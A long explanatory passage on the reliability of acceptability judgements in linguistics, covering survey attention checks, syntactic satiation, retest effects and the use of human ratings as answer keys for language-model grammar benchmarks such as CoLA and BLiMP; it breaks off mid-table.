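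All these checks are meant to detect people who do not read the items. Häussler and Juzek wrote that an item such as "Repeat your previous judgement" works against bots (programs that fill in surveys automatically), though people spot it easily. It worked against programs that clicked without understanding the text, but a language model can follow the instruction, recognise that "There music in the air is" is bad, and notice a misplaced "not" that a tired person would overlook. A program can also wait a few seconds before each answer. These checks still give a reason to exclude participants who fail them, but passing is no longer good evidence that a person gave the answers.

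Random clicks weaken contrasts, but automated answers could also strengthen them, because a language model may have learned the published examples or the rule behind them. Suppose that speakers are evenly split on a contrast and that 20% of the answers come from a model that always picks the unstarred sentence. Then 60% of the answers (0.8 × 50% + 20%) would agree with the linguist. Reversing the order of the sentences would not help, and adding more participants from the same source would make the false preference more statistically significant. The 60% rule would make matters worse, because it would keep every automated participant and exclude only people. If many accounts use the same model, their combined answers may provide little more information than those of a single participant.

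None of the experiments in the table measured automated answers, so they give no estimate of how common such answers are in acceptability surveys now. The three large English studies appeared in 2013, 2016 and 2018, before the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 gave ordinary survey workers access to capable language models. This problem therefore does not affect their results, but their rates of careless answering are a poor guide to the rates in a new online survey.

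The most promising safeguards work independently of participants' answers. Pieper and colleagues note that some newer recruitment platforms for researchers vet participants in advance and block bots. They consider one of these, Prolific, the most suitable for acceptability experiments because it offers detailed screening by language. Vetting establishes who owns an account, but the owner can still paste the questions into a chatbot. This is much harder in a supervised laboratory session, so researchers could repeat part of an online survey in a laboratory, as Sprouse did for other reasons in 2011, to test whether the two samples still agree.

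## How repetition and order change judgements

Satiation is a rise in the acceptability of a sentence type after repeated exposure to it. For example, "What does Henry wonder whether George discovered?" sounds wrong to many English speakers the first time they read it. After they read "Who does John wonder whether Mary likes?" and a few more questions of the same kind, the next one may sound merely clumsy. Linguists also call satiation "the linguist's disease" because they so often experience it themselves. It affects people who read every sentence properly, so attention checks do not detect it.

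### Snyder's experiment and the attempts to repeat it

William Snyder published the first experimental test of satiation in 2000. He gave 22 undergraduates a yes-no task with 50 questions: five examples of each of seven unacceptable types, and 15 acceptable questions. He divided them into blocks of ten, each with one question of every unacceptable type and three acceptable ones. A context sentence, such as "Mary put a box on the table" for "What did Mary put on the table?", made the intended meaning of each question clear. Snyder varied the order of the blocks so that easier questions at the end could not explain a rise in yes answers. He counted a speaker as having satiated on a type if they said yes to it more often in the last two blocks than in the first two.

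Most of the seven types involve islands, parts of a sentence that a question word normally cannot move out of. The last column of the table gives the pooled result from *A Meta-analysis of syntactic satiation in extraction from islands* (Lu, Frank and Degen, 2024), which combined 25 experiments and gave more weight to the more precise ones.

| Type | Example | Snyder, 2000 | 25 experiments pooled |
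|---|---|---|---|
| *Whether*-island | Who does John wonder whether Mary likes? | Rise | Rise |
| Complex noun phrase | Who does Mary believe the claim that John likes? | Rise | Rise |
| Subject island | What does John know that a bottle of fell on the floor? | Marginal | Rise |
| Adjunct island | Who did John talk with Mary after seeing? | No change | Rise |
| *That*-trace | Who does Mary think that likes John? | No change | Rise |
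| *Want for* | Who does John want for Mary to meet? | No change | Rise |
| Left branch | How many did John buy books? | No change | No evidence of a rise |

Snyder proposed satiation as a source of evidence for linguistic theory. If repetition improves judgements of some types of unacceptable sentence but not others, the types are probably bad for different reasons. Braze (2002) found a similar division, with judgements improving for *whether*-islands but not for adjunct islands. But Jon Sprouse, who later led the English retests, could not reproduce the effect. According to Lu and colleagues, he found no significant satiation in three replications with 21 or 22 speakers each, two experiments with ten examples of each type, or five experiments that used magnitude estimation.

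The effect may be too small for experiments of this size. Lu and colleagues estimate that acceptability, on a scale from 0 to 1, rises by 0.030 with each further *whether*-island and by 0.017 with each further subject island. In Snyder's design, the last two examples of a type come on average three places later than the first two, so the share of yes answers should rise by about 9 percentage points for *whether*-islands and 5 for subject islands. Since 22 speakers give 44 answers to two examples, that is about four extra yes answers for *whether*-islands and two for subject islands.

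In Snyder's *On the Nature of Syntactic Satiation* (2022), a group of 20 speakers satiated only on *whether*-islands, but a group of 151 also satiated on complex noun phrases. Both types had shown clear effects in Snyder's 2000 study. Snyder suggested that differences in the rating scale, the number of repetitions or the use of context sentences might explain the conflicting results in the literature. Lu and colleagues tested all three and found a significant difference only for context sentences, which Sprouse's replications had left out. Ratings of subject islands rose by 0.024 per repetition with context sentences and by 0.011 without them.

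The pooled estimates may still be somewhat too high. For *whether*-islands and complex noun phrases, there was only marginal evidence that less precise experiments tended to report larger effects, which can happen when null results stay unpublished. Lu and colleagues measured the rise in ratings for the bad sentences alone, because many of the experiments had no matched good sentences or had not shared the data for them. If ratings for good sentences rose just as much, the contrast between good and bad sentences would be unchanged.

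### Four explanations

To understand "Who does Mary believe the claim that John likes?", a reader has to hold "who" in memory until they can interpret it as the object of "likes", while working through another noun and another clause. According to the processing explanation, the sentence is grammatical but hard, like the centre-embedded sentences, and practice makes it easier. If practice could help only with difficulty and never with a violation of the grammar, researchers could use satiation to find out why a sentence sounds bad, which they cannot do from ratings alone.

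According to the learning explanation, speakers keep an unconscious estimate of how common each construction is, and every example they meet raises it. The estimate rises most for rare constructions because they were least expected. A third possibility is that people's use of the scale drifts regardless of which sentences they judge.

Sprouse proposed the fourth explanation in 2009. Snyder's list had 35 bad questions and 15 good ones. A speaker who expects about half the answers to be yes will notice that most have been no, and may begin to say yes more often to balance them. Sprouse called this an equalisation strategy. If he is right, the questionnaire causes satiation, which then has no bearing on grammar.

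| Explanation | On a list with as many good sentences as bad | Other kinds of bad sentence | At a later session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier processing | Still a rise | No rise, unless they pose the same difficulty | Some of the rise may remain, if the practice lasts |
| Learning the construction | Still a rise | No rise, except perhaps in related constructions | Some of the rise remains |
| Drift in scale use | Still a rise | The same rise, at least from the same starting level | Probably a fresh start |
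| Equalisation | No rise | The same rise | A fresh start with each list |

In *Long-term effects of repeated exposure to Subject Island constructions*, Chaves and Francis (2024) had each speaker rate 20 questions from 1 to 7. Five were subject islands, such as "Which artist does the son of frequently collaborate with the daughter of the Governor?" Five were controls with the gap in the object ("...does the daughter of the Governor frequently collaborate with the son of?"), five were good fillers, and five were bad fillers with an error unrelated to islands, such as a missing "about". The speakers then did a reading task that contained eight more subject islands, and rated 20 new questions. The analysis included 72 people, and 52 of them came back three weeks later for a second session with new sentences.

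| Average rating | First block | Last block, same day | First block, three weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject islands | 2.88 | 3.87 | 3.22 |
| Object controls | 4.18 | 4.49 | 4.13 |
| Good fillers | 4.99 | 6.51 | 5.61 |
| Bad fillers | 2.75 | 3.15 | 2.24 |

(The article gives exactly the same averages for the last block of both sessions, almost certainly through a copying mistake, so the table omits the second set.)

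Half the questions in each rating block were bad, yet ratings of the subject islands rose by a full point. Equalisation should have raised ratings of the bad fillers too, but their rise was not significant. The balance was slightly off, since the object controls are awkward and the average rating in the first block was 3.7, a little below the midpoint, but this left speakers little to even out. Lu and colleagues also consider equalisation an inadequate explanation and cite experiments by several other groups. Equalisation may still have contributed to the rises in Snyder's list, which was much less balanced.

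Drift is harder to exclude. Chaves and Francis report that Brown and colleagues found in 2021 that both grammatical and ungrammatical constructions became more acceptable with repetition if they started in the middle of the scale. If left-branch questions start near the bottom, that could also explain why their ratings did not rise in the meta-analysis. In the new experiment, subject islands and bad fillers started at nearly the same level, but only the islands rose significantly. A drift that depends on the starting level would not explain this difference. The comparison isn't entirely fair, though, because the bad fillers contained various errors and no single error appeared as often as the subject islands did, as a reviewer of the article pointed out. Answering this objection would require a list that repeats one such error as often as the subject islands.

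Speakers seem to transfer what they learn to related sentences. Lu and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which exposure to one type of island changed the ratings of another. In a 2021 experiment, ratings of subject islands and *whether*-islands rose overall, and rose further when the test sentences came from the same speaker as the earlier ones. The further rise is much easier to explain if people learn who uses a construction than if they are only balancing their answers.

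About a third of the rise in ratings for subject islands remained after three weeks. To check that the later sentences were not simply more acceptable, Chaves and Francis gave the second session to new people, who rated its subject islands significantly lower than the returning speakers did. Snyder had tested 22 speakers twice, four weeks apart, and found a lasting rise for *whether*-islands but none for subject islands. However, his speakers saw only five subject islands per session and answered yes or no, and they had not become more accepting of them during either session, so there was no rise that could have lasted.

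The results favour learning or easier processing over a change in answering habits, at least for subject islands. They do not clearly distinguish learning from easier processing, since the effect of practice with a difficult structure could also last for weeks. Learning does not easily explain the results for left-branch questions, because people easily understand "How many did John buy books?" and so should be able to get used to it. Lu and colleagues suggest that speakers may resist a construction when an obviously better version exists ("How many books did John buy?"), but nobody had tested this when they wrote.

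It also now seems less likely that satiation can separate hard sentences from ungrammatical ones. Ratings rose for six of the seven sentence types in the meta-analysis, so by this test all six would be grammatical. But nobody has worked out a processing explanation for *that*-trace questions or for *want for*, and many speakers dislike even "I want for Mary to buy a cake", where no question word has moved. It seems more likely that repeated exposure can also make some ungrammatical sentences sound better. In the pooled data, both subject and adjunct islands satiate, which removes some linguists' argument that the two must have different causes because only subject islands do.

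A rise in ratings does not show which part of a sentence people have got used to. "What did you make the claim that John bought?" has a long distance between "what" and its gap, a complicated noun phrase, and possibly an island violation on top. Lu and colleagues therefore recommend comparing four types:

- Who claimed that John bought a car?
- What did you claim that John bought?
- Who made the claim that John bought a car?
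- What did you make the claim that John bought?

The drop in rating from the first question to the second is the effect of distance alone. If the drop from the third to the fourth is larger, the difference between the two drops is the island penalty. Suppose the drops are 1 point and 3 points at the start of the experiment, so the penalty is 2. If they are 0.5 and 2.5 at the end, speakers have got used to long distances, but the penalty is unchanged. If they are 1 and 2, the penalty has halved.

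### Practice, contrast and fatigue

Some order effects can occur with any construction. At the start of a survey, speakers have to guess how good and how bad the sentences will get. Someone who gives the first mediocre sentence a 2 has little room left to rate terrible ones lower. First impressions can also influence later answers. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported in 1974 that people who quickly estimated 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 gave much higher answers than people who saw the same numbers in ascending order. Practice items that range from good to terrible give speakers a chance to settle on how to use the scale.

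The four practice items before each block in Chaves and Francis's experiment may not have been enough to get participants used to the task. Ratings of the good fillers rose by 1.5 points on the first day, more than ratings of the subject islands, although speakers had little to learn about ordinary English questions. Perhaps speakers were cautious at first, or ordinary questions sounded better by contrast after so many odd ones. A difference between the fillers in the two blocks could also have caused the rise.

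Ratings then dipped towards the end of the last block, and the downward trend was significant for the good fillers. Chaves and Francis suspect fatigue or declining motivation. The session took only 19 minutes on average, so fatigue could be a larger problem in the much longer rating survey by Mahowald and colleagues.

Randomising the order of sentences keeps practice and fatigue from biasing contrasts. If tired speakers rate everything half a point lower in the second half of the experiment, and all the starred sentences are in that half, the results will show a half-point contrast even where none exists. When each speaker gets a different random order, fatigue lowers the ratings of both sentences in a contrast equally on average, though it still adds noise.

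Random order does not remove satiation, because ratings of the starred type rise with each example, wherever the examples appear. For subject islands, the estimated rise is 0.1 points per repetition on a 7-point scale. If a speaker rates eight of them, the average rating will be about 0.35 points above the first, so an initial contrast of one point will shrink to about 0.65 if ratings of the good sentences don't change. This calculation assumes a constant rise, but the actual rise is probably steeper at first and then levels off.

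Fillers put other sentences between the examples, which may let satiation fade. Lu and colleagues could not test this because too few experiments reported how many fillers they used. Fillers can also make half of the whole list good, so that speakers have no reason to even out their answers. The surest protection is to show each speaker only one example of a type and give the other examples to other people. Sprouse and colleagues did this in their 2013 rating experiments, where each speaker saw both members of a contrast once. Neither satiation within a type nor an unbalanced list can therefore explain much of their result. Mahowald and colleagues showed three examples of each type. At the rates from the meta-analysis, that would raise the average rating for a satiating type by only 0.1 to 0.2 points.

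### Retesting speakers who have changed

A retest with the same people is meant to repeat the original measurement, but the first test may have changed how the sentences sound to them. New wording stops speakers from repeating remembered answers, but it doesn't remove this effect, because satiation carries over to new sentences of the same type, as it did throughout Chaves and Francis's experiment.

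How much a shift in ratings affects the results depends on whether it is the same for every sentence. If every rating shifts by the same amount, the two tests still correlate perfectly, because each sentence stays the same distance from the mean. The contrasts between sentences also stay the same, because the shift cancels when one rating is subtracted from another. Only the averages change, which matters if a researcher wants to know whether a sentence lies above or below the midpoint of the scale.

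If only one starred type satiates, its contrast shrinks, and the correlation may hardly register it. Here are six invented ratings from a first test and two possible retests:

| Sentence | First test | Retest, everything up by 0.5 | Retest, one type satiates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast 1, unstarred | 6.5 | 7.0 | 6.5 |
| Contrast 1, starred | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Contrast 2, unstarred | 6.0 | 6.5 | 6.0 |
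| Contrast 2, starred | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Contrast 3, unstarred | 4.2 | 4.7 | 4.2 |
| Contrast 3, starred | 3.0 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| Correlation with first test | – | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Size of contrast 3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.2 |

Contrast 3 has nearly disappeared even though the correlation is 0.98, which would normally count as excellent reliability. Calculating z-scores separately for each session removes the uniform shift but not the selective one. A similar change occurred in Chaves and Francis's experiment, where the gap between object controls and subject islands fell from 1.30 points in the first block of the first day to 0.62 in the second. By the last block of the second session, the gap was no longer significant.

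Selective satiation could therefore have occurred despite the high correlations that Langsford and colleagues found when they retested the same speakers after a distractor task. The number of contrasts that gained or lost significance is better evidence. On the Likert scale, it was lower with the same people than with new ones, so a single earlier exposure cannot have erased many contrasts. That is expected if each exposure adds only a tenth or two of a point to a rating. A linguist who has considered the same starred sentence fifty times may have shifted much further, so rechecking it without consulting other speakers is a poor test of the original judgement.

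Waiting longer between tests helps only partly, since some of the effect can last three weeks or more. Testing new speakers avoids the problem, but differences between people add to the error. An experimenter who needs the same people can at least report the change in each contrast along with the correlation, and include a group that takes only the second test, as Chaves and Francis did.

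## Human judgements as the answer key for language models

A language model is a program trained to predict the next word of a text. Researchers test how much grammar it has learned by comparing its output with human acceptability judgements, so any error in the judgements affects the model's score.

### From published examples to test sets

The largest early test is the Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability (CoLA), which Warstadt, Singh and Bowman (2018) introduced in *Neural Network Acceptability Judgments*. They collected 10,657 English sentences from 23 textbooks, articles and other works in linguistics, including 948 from the Adger textbook that Sprouse and Almeida had retested. Each sentence is labelled good or bad according to the original author's verdict. They dropped sentences marked "?" and counted "??" as bad. They also left out sentences that are bad only under one meaning, such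 as "He loves John" when it is meant to say that John loves himself. A model learns from some of the labelled sentences and then classifies others one at a time. About 70% of the sentences are labelled good, so a model that always answered "good" would be right about 70% of the time.

*BLiMP* (2019) introduced a benchmark of minimal pairs that requires no training on labels. It has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs, which a program generated from templates. A typical pair contrasts "Victoria finds this book" with "Victoria finds these book". A model passes if it gives the better sentence the higher probability.

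Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition*, built a third test from the textbook and journal retests. Their LI-Adger set has 519 sentence types with eight sentences each, arranged into 2,391 pairs. The sentences are more varied than BLiMP's, and each has graded human ratings.

Other researchers have made similar tests for other languages, including *JCoLA* (2023), a Japanese counterpart of CoLA, and QFrBLiMP, a set of sentence pairs in Quebec French. Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, reanalysed the individual human answers for QFrBLiMP and BLiMP. The table shows how often people agreed with the labels.

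| Test | Material that people judged | Individual agreement | Majority agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 200 single English sentences | 86.1% | 87% |
| JCoLA | 200 single Japanese sentences | 75.9% | 79.5% |
| BLiMP | 335 English pairs | 88.6% | 96.4% |
| QFrBLiMP | 1,693 Quebec French pairs | 86% | 93.4% |

For the LI-Adger set, the closest human figures are the convergence rates of the retests, 98% for the textbook and 95% for the journal.

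CoLA's judges were five PhD students in linguistics, and most of their disagreement with its labels was shared by the group rather than due to individual slips. Their majority verdict matched the label on 87% of sentences. If each student had matched it 86% of the time and their mistakes had been independent, the majority would have matched it 98% of the time. Each student also agreed with the majority on 93% of sentences. Warstadt and colleagues attribute about two points of the disagreement with the labels to scanning errors and the rest to missing context or dialect differences. For the pairs, the majority did seven or eight points better than individuals, which fits the earlier finding that authors are better at ordering two sentences than at labelling one.

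Some of these figures partly reflect selection. BLiMP kept a set only if the majority backed the label in at least four of the five pairs checked, which removed two sets. The 99.5% of its pairs that were not checked take their labels from the template alone. JCoLA went further in another part of its corpus and deleted 380 of 1,751 sentences because the majority disagreed with the label. Majority agreement in that part is now 100% by construction, so it is not evidence that the labels were reliable.

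### Why probability works for pairs

A model calculates the probability of a sentence one word at a time:

log P(sentence) = sum of log P(each word, given the words before it)

This number depends on much more than grammar. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, treat it as the result of two things: how likely anyone is to express a given message, and how likely they are to make an error in doing so. Let *m* be the probability of the message, *e* the probability of an error, and *K* the number of different errors that a speaker could make. Then, roughly:

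P(good sentence) = *m*(1 − *e*)

P(bad sentence with one error) = *m* × *e*(1 − *e*) / *K*

The probability of the good sentence divided by that of the bad one is *K* / *e*, because *m* cancels. If one sentence in 100 contains an error, and there are ten possible errors, the good sentence is 1,000 times as probable as the bad one, however odd the message. But *m* does not cancel if the two sentences express different messages. GPT-2, a 2019 model, gave "The moons emerge" a lower probability than "The moon emerge", presumably because people seldom write about more than one moon.

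Hu and colleagues confirmed that probability separates good and bad sentences much less well when they aren't compared in minimal pairs. They pooled sentences from several test sets and calculated how often a randomly chosen good sentence scored higher than a randomly chosen bad one. This measure, known as AUC, is 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect separation. No version of the probability score had an AUC above 0.75, although the same models scored the good sentence higher in about 80% of minimal pairs.

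Some contrasts in linguistics articles are unsuitable for testing language models. One from *Linguistic Inquiry* compares a sentence about apples that "fell just a short fall" with "The submarine emerged an abrupt emergence". Readers can judge which sounds more acceptable, but the sentences' probabilities differ for reasons unrelated to grammar. Hu and colleagues therefore discarded the quarter of pairs whose wording differed most. Among the remaining pairs, larger differences in human ratings went with larger differences in log probability.

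### Where recent models stand

In 2019, a model that used only sequences of up to five words chose correctly in about 60% of BLiMP's pairs. *FreqBLiMP* (White and Arase, 2026) tested seven much larger models, including two from Google's Gemma 4 family. All seven were base models, trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. They averaged 79.7%, nine points below the average person.

That score underestimates what recent models can do. White and Arase also made new pairs from BLiMP's templates. The larger Gemma 4 model scored 77.4% on these by probability, and its instruction-trained version scored only 58.9%. But that version reached 88.3% when they asked it whether each sentence was acceptable and compared the probabilities of "yes". Training a model to hold conversations apparently makes the probability of a bare sentence a poorer guide to whether the sentence is grammatical.

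Tang and Qu asked three 2026 models (Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna) to choose between the sentences in each BLiMP pair. The models agreed with the human majority on 94% to 95% of pairs. A single person agreed with the majority of the others on 87%, and a panel of five people on 93%. By this measure, current models predict the majority's choice better than one person does. This is less surprising than it sounds, because one person's answers include slips and personal habits that a majority vote removes.

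A high score does not show that a model uses grammar the way people do. For each of BLiMP's 67 sets, Vázquez Martínez and colleagues wrote a simple rule that ignores sentence structure. In the sets on subject–verb agreement, for example, the relevant noun is always the first one, so matching the verb to the first noun is enough. The rules averaged 84%, more than White and Arase's seven models. The comparison favours the rules, because their writers knew what each set was testing, but it shows that many pairs can be judged correctly with little syntax.

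### What wrong labels do to a score

Suppose 5 of 100 labels contradict speakers' judgements. A model that always matches speakers will score 95, so a model that scores 99 must have matched at least four of the wrong labels.

| Score against the labels | Wrong labels matched, at least | Possible agreement with speakers |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0 | 85–95% |
| 95 | 0 | 90–100% |
| 99 | 4 | 94–96% |
| 100 | 5 | 95% |

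A rise from 95 to 99 can therefore mean that a model has become less like the speakers. But a model could also score 95 by matching all five wrong labels and missing five right ones. Researchers need the human answers for each item to tell how closely a model agrees with the speakers.

Of the 348 BLiMP pairs that Tang and Qu examined, 19 (5.5%) had a label that no more than half of the judges supported. A system that always followed the human majority would have scored 94.5%. The majority vote of the three models matched the label in about 98% of pairs, and the published counts imply that these included 17 of the 19. Most of the models' lead over people on this test comes from pairs where the models matched the label and people did not.

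Language models are therefore poor tools for finding bad labels, even though human judges are slow and expensive. Tang and Qu found that many of the pairs a model flags are good pairs that other models get wrong. They used ratings from Gemini to filter the English and French pairs, then tested ten smaller open models. Among pairs whose labels people supported, the open models' accuracy was 18.9 points lower on the flagged pairs than on the rest. Deleting every flagged pair raised their scores by 5.6 points more than deleting the same number at random. In the French set, the filter removed 426 pairs, but only 85 of them had labels that people did not support, and it missed another 27 such pairs. Filtering in this way makes a test easier for models without making its labels match speakers' judgements much better.

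### Ties

Taken together, the 19 pairs are closer to ties than to reversals, so calling all their labels wrong is too harsh. On pairs that most other judges did not support, a newly drawn judge still chose the intended sentence about 53% of the time. In one pair, judges split evenly between "James is pleasant to flee from", which is supposed to be good, and "James is apt to flee from", which is supposed to be bad.

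In forced-choice retests of the 249 contrasts from *Linguistic Inquiry*, speakers reversed six and showed no clear preference in ten. Neither answer is right when speakers have no preference, but a two-answer test still counts one as correct. Scored against the published judgements, a model that matched speakers on every clear contrast and guessed on the ten ties would get between 93.6% and 97.6%, with an average of 95.6%. A difference of two percentage points between models in this range may therefore be due to chance alone.

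Researchers could drop the ties, but then they would have to decide how large a preference must be to count, and with more judges some ties would become small preferences. It is better to collect graded ratings and test whether a model's scores differ a lot where people's ratings do and only a little where people's ratings are close. According to *BLiMP-RO* (2026), which describes a Romanian benchmark, the developers of the Dutch and Turkish versions of BLiMP collected graded ratings and reported them separately from agreement with the label.

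### Graded ratings and the noise ceiling

With graded data, the usual measure of success is the correlation between the model's scores and the average human ratings. Errors in the ratings lower this correlation even if the model is perfect, because they increase the spread of the ratings without adding to the covariance:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of model scores × reliability of human ratings)

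A model gives a sentence the same probability every time, so its reliability is 1. If the human ratings have a reliability of 0.90, the highest correlation with them that any model can be expected to reach, called the noise ceiling, is √0.90, or about 0.95. A model with an observed correlation of 0.76 would have a true correlation of 0.76 / 0.95, or 0.80.

Tjuatja, Neubig and colleagues (2024), in *What Goes Into a LM Acceptability Judgment?*, compared model probabilities with the ratings of 1,450 sentences from the 2013 journal retest. They estimated the upper limit for a model by splitting each sentence's raters into two random groups and correlating the groups' averages, which gave 0.860. That limit is too low because each group's average uses only half of the ratings. The Spearman–Brown formula corrects for this and puts the reliability of the full averages at (2 × 0.860) / 1.860, or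 0.92. The highest correlation a model without noise could reach is the square root of that reliability, 0.96. The gap between the models and the upper limit was therefore about 0.10 wider than the researchers' comparison suggests.

Single sentences cannot be compared by raw probability, because every extra word lowers it and so does every rare word. People's ratings depend much less on either. The usual correction is the syntactic log-odds ratio, or SLOR:

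SLOR = (log P(sentence) − log P(words alone)) / length

Here P(words alone) is the product of the words' overall frequencies. Suppose two five-word sentences differ only in a name, and the rarer name lowers the sentence's log probability from −30 to −37. If it also lowers log P(words alone) from −40 to −47, both sentences have a SLOR of 2, so the name's rarity does not affect the score.

SLOR adjusts for length and frequency in the same way for every model. Tjuatja and colleagues instead used the human ratings to estimate how much adjustment each model needs. They found that SLOR corrected too much for both, and that larger models needed less correction for frequency because they were better at predicting rare words from context. For two of the larger models, the new method raised the correlation by 0.17, to roughly 0.66 judging from the reported reduction in error. The models date from 2022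 and 2023, so the correlation itself is mainly of historical interest. The improvement is still relevant because it came entirely from a change in the formula, which shows that a low correlation may be due to the scoring method.

Word choice can also make a model look erratic. In the LI-Adger set, average human ratings of the eight sentences of one type differed by 0.29 standard deviations. The scores of the neural models tested by Vázquez Martínez and colleagues differed by 0.45 to 0.55, and they conclude that the models judge sentences differently from people. However, a crude model based on three-word sequences came closest to the human figure, at 0.33, so varying about as much as people do is not evidence that a model has a humanlike grammar.

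### Newer models and the effect of context

Lappin (2026), in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, reviews a series of experiments that he and Jey Han Lau began with other colleagues in the 2010s. The test sentences came from ordinary text rather than linguists' examples. The researchers machine-translated many of them into another language and back, then asked people to rate the results, some of which were slightly or badly garbled.

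| Models | Source of the scores | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network, 2017 | Adjusted probability | 0.53 |
| BERT and XLNet, 2020 | Adjusted probability | 0.70–0.74 |
| Open models, 2026 | Adjusted probability | 0.72–0.79 |
| GPT-4o, InternVL3 and Qwen2.5, 2026 | Ratings that the models gave when asked | 0.84–0.89 |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because the sentences changed and the 2026 experiment correlated ranks rather than scores. Still, a correlation of 0.89 is close to the ceiling of 0.95. This result may not extend to subtle contrasts, since garbled translations probably vary more in quality than the sentences linguists argue about, and a wider range of quality makes high correlations easier to reach.

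The experiments also compared ratings of sentences shown alone with ratings of sentences shown after a short text. After a text, people rated bad sentences higher and good ones lower. This compression occurred even when the text was irrelevant, and Lappin attributes it to the effort of reading the text. A relevant text also helped people make sense of faulty sentences, so the ratings of bad sentences rose more. A later analysis ruled out regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme scores to be less extreme when measured again.

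Compression also lowers the noise ceiling. Suppose the true scores have a variance of 9 and the errors a variance of 1, so the reliability is 0.90. If context halves the spread of the true scores, their variance falls to 2.25. If the error variance stays at 1, the reliability falls to 2.25 / 3.25, or 0.69, and the ceiling drops from 0.95 to 0.83. A model could then appear to do worse in context only because the human ratings are less reliable.

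When the 2026 experiment replaced the text with a picture, the compression more or less disappeared from people's ratings but not from the models'. Lappin suggests that people can ignore a picture while judging a sentence, whereas a model processes it as part of the input. So a model that closely matches human ratings in one setting can still respond quite differently from people when the setting changes.

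Earlier sentences also affect which sentence in a minimal pair a model prefers. *Language model acceptability judgements are not always robust to context* (2022) reports that accuracy rose by up to 20 percentage points when grammatical sentences came before the pair, and fell sharply when the earlier sentences were ungrammatical. Unrelated text made almost no difference. People and models therefore take slightly different tests, since people in an acceptability experiment have usually read dozens of other sentences before any given item, while researchers normally give a model each sentence by itself.

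### Rare words and the human answer key

The two sentences of a minimal pair usually have similar lengths and word frequencies, so most of the need to correct their probabilities for these factors disappears. But a set built from common words does not show whether a model's preferences hold for rare ones. White and Arase therefore filled BLiMP's templates with words from three frequency bands. Sentences with rarer words had much lower probabilities, but average accuracy fell only from 77.5% to 76.0%. The decline was concentrated in pairs that depend on knowing a particular word. Accuracy fell by 14 points on the set that tests whether a verb can be passive, which includes the pair "These enterprisers were lugged by the gasman" and the ungrammatical "These enterprisers were lolled by the gasman".

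Three native speakers had trouble with the same kinds of pair. In sets where the models' performance declined, these speakers could not decide on 16% of pairs with common words and 33% of pairs with very rare ones. When they did decide, their agreement with the label fell from 98% for common words to 88% for very rare ones. White and Arase then removed the doubtful labels, keeping only pairs where at least two of the three speakers agreed with the label. For these sets, the models' decline under yes-or-no scoring shrank by more than a third, from 6.7 points to 4.2.

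### Examples the models may have seen

Many test sentences come from published books and articles, and the test sets themselves are online. A model's training data may therefore include a test sentence with its asterisk and an explanation of why it is bad. That would help the model classify the sentence or answer a question about it. The effect on the probability the model assigns to the sentence is less obvious, because textbooks print bad sentences as well as good ones, and training on a sentence of either kind makes it more probable.

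Testing models on new sentences partly checks whether they have memorised the test items. White and Arase's new pairs with common words were harder than the original BLiMP pairs for six of the seven base models, but the median drop was only 1.6 points, so the scores cannot depend much on memory of exact sentences. Even that drop may have another cause, since people also found the new sentences less natural. The 2026 experiment in Lappin's review avoided the memorisation problem by using sentences that appeared online after the models' training. However, new sentences do not remove the influence of a rule that a model has read about.

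Models' answers may be more revealing where speakers reject the label. A model that had learned only from ordinary usage should agree with the label on a tie about half the time. The combined vote of Tang and Qu's three models agreed with it on 17 of 19 unsupported pairs, which would happen by chance less than once in 2,000 trials. Perhaps the models had seen BLiMP, or had learned the textbook rule behind each template and applied it where speakers do not. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations, but either would make the models' answers less independent of the linguists' judgements than a new speaker's answers would be.

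### Should a model match speakers at all?

All these calculations treat speakers' answers as the standard. Some linguists would object that a theory of grammar is not meant to predict average ratings. On this view, a model of grammar should accept centre-embedded sentences and reject "More people have been to Russia than I have", although speakers tend to do the reverse. If models were scored against correct theoretical labels, the maximum score would be 100, even if raters disagreed with some of the labels.

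Critics of language models add that probability is the wrong quantity for measuring grammaticality. Roni Katzir wrote in 2023 that the distinction between likelihood and grammaticality is "entirely foreign" to these models. Evelina Leivada and colleagues argue that a model that can tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones only in matched pairs differs from people, who can judge a sentence alone. Hu and colleagues reply that we should expect poor separation of unpaired sentences from a system that has learned both grammar and what people tend to say. Their argument explains why the probabilities of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences overlap, but it doesn't show that a model represents grammaticality separately from likelihood.

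In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) looked for a representation of grammaticality in the models' internal activity. They took 50,000 sentences from ordinary texts and damaged a copy of each by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal values, to tell the intact sentences from the damaged ones. Without training on linguists' examples, the probe separated good and bad sentences in CoLA and BLiMP better than probability did. It was worse than probability at distinguishing plausible from implausible sentences, and its scores correlated only weakly with probability. A probe trained on English also worked in other languages, and for one Gemma 2 model it raised the AUC for Swedish from 0.66 to 0.83.

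This is good evidence against the strongest form of Katzir's claim, but it does not settle which answer key is right. A label based on theory still depends on someone's acceptability judgements, and if most speakers disagree with that label, the theory may need correcting. Marking a model wrong for agreeing with those speakers would then be circular. Centre-embedded sentences would be a more useful test, because linguists can explain their low ratings independently, by the limits of memory. If the probe accepted those sentences and rejected the one about Russia, it would be tracking something closer to grammaticality than to the ratings.

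## Asking language models for judgements, and asking again

Researchers can also treat a language model as a participant by asking it whether a sentence is good, then asking again. Its answers look like a person's, but they change for different reasons.

### The exchange in PNAS

In *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy* (PNAS, 2023), Dentella, Günther and Leivada asked two versions of GPT-3 and an early ChatGPT to judge 80 English sentences, half grammatical and half ungrammatical. The sentences covered eight phenomena, such as centre embedding and adverb order. The researchers gave each model each sentence ten times, with the question "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?"

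| Model | Correct | Answered "yes" | Correct on good sentences | Correct on bad sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
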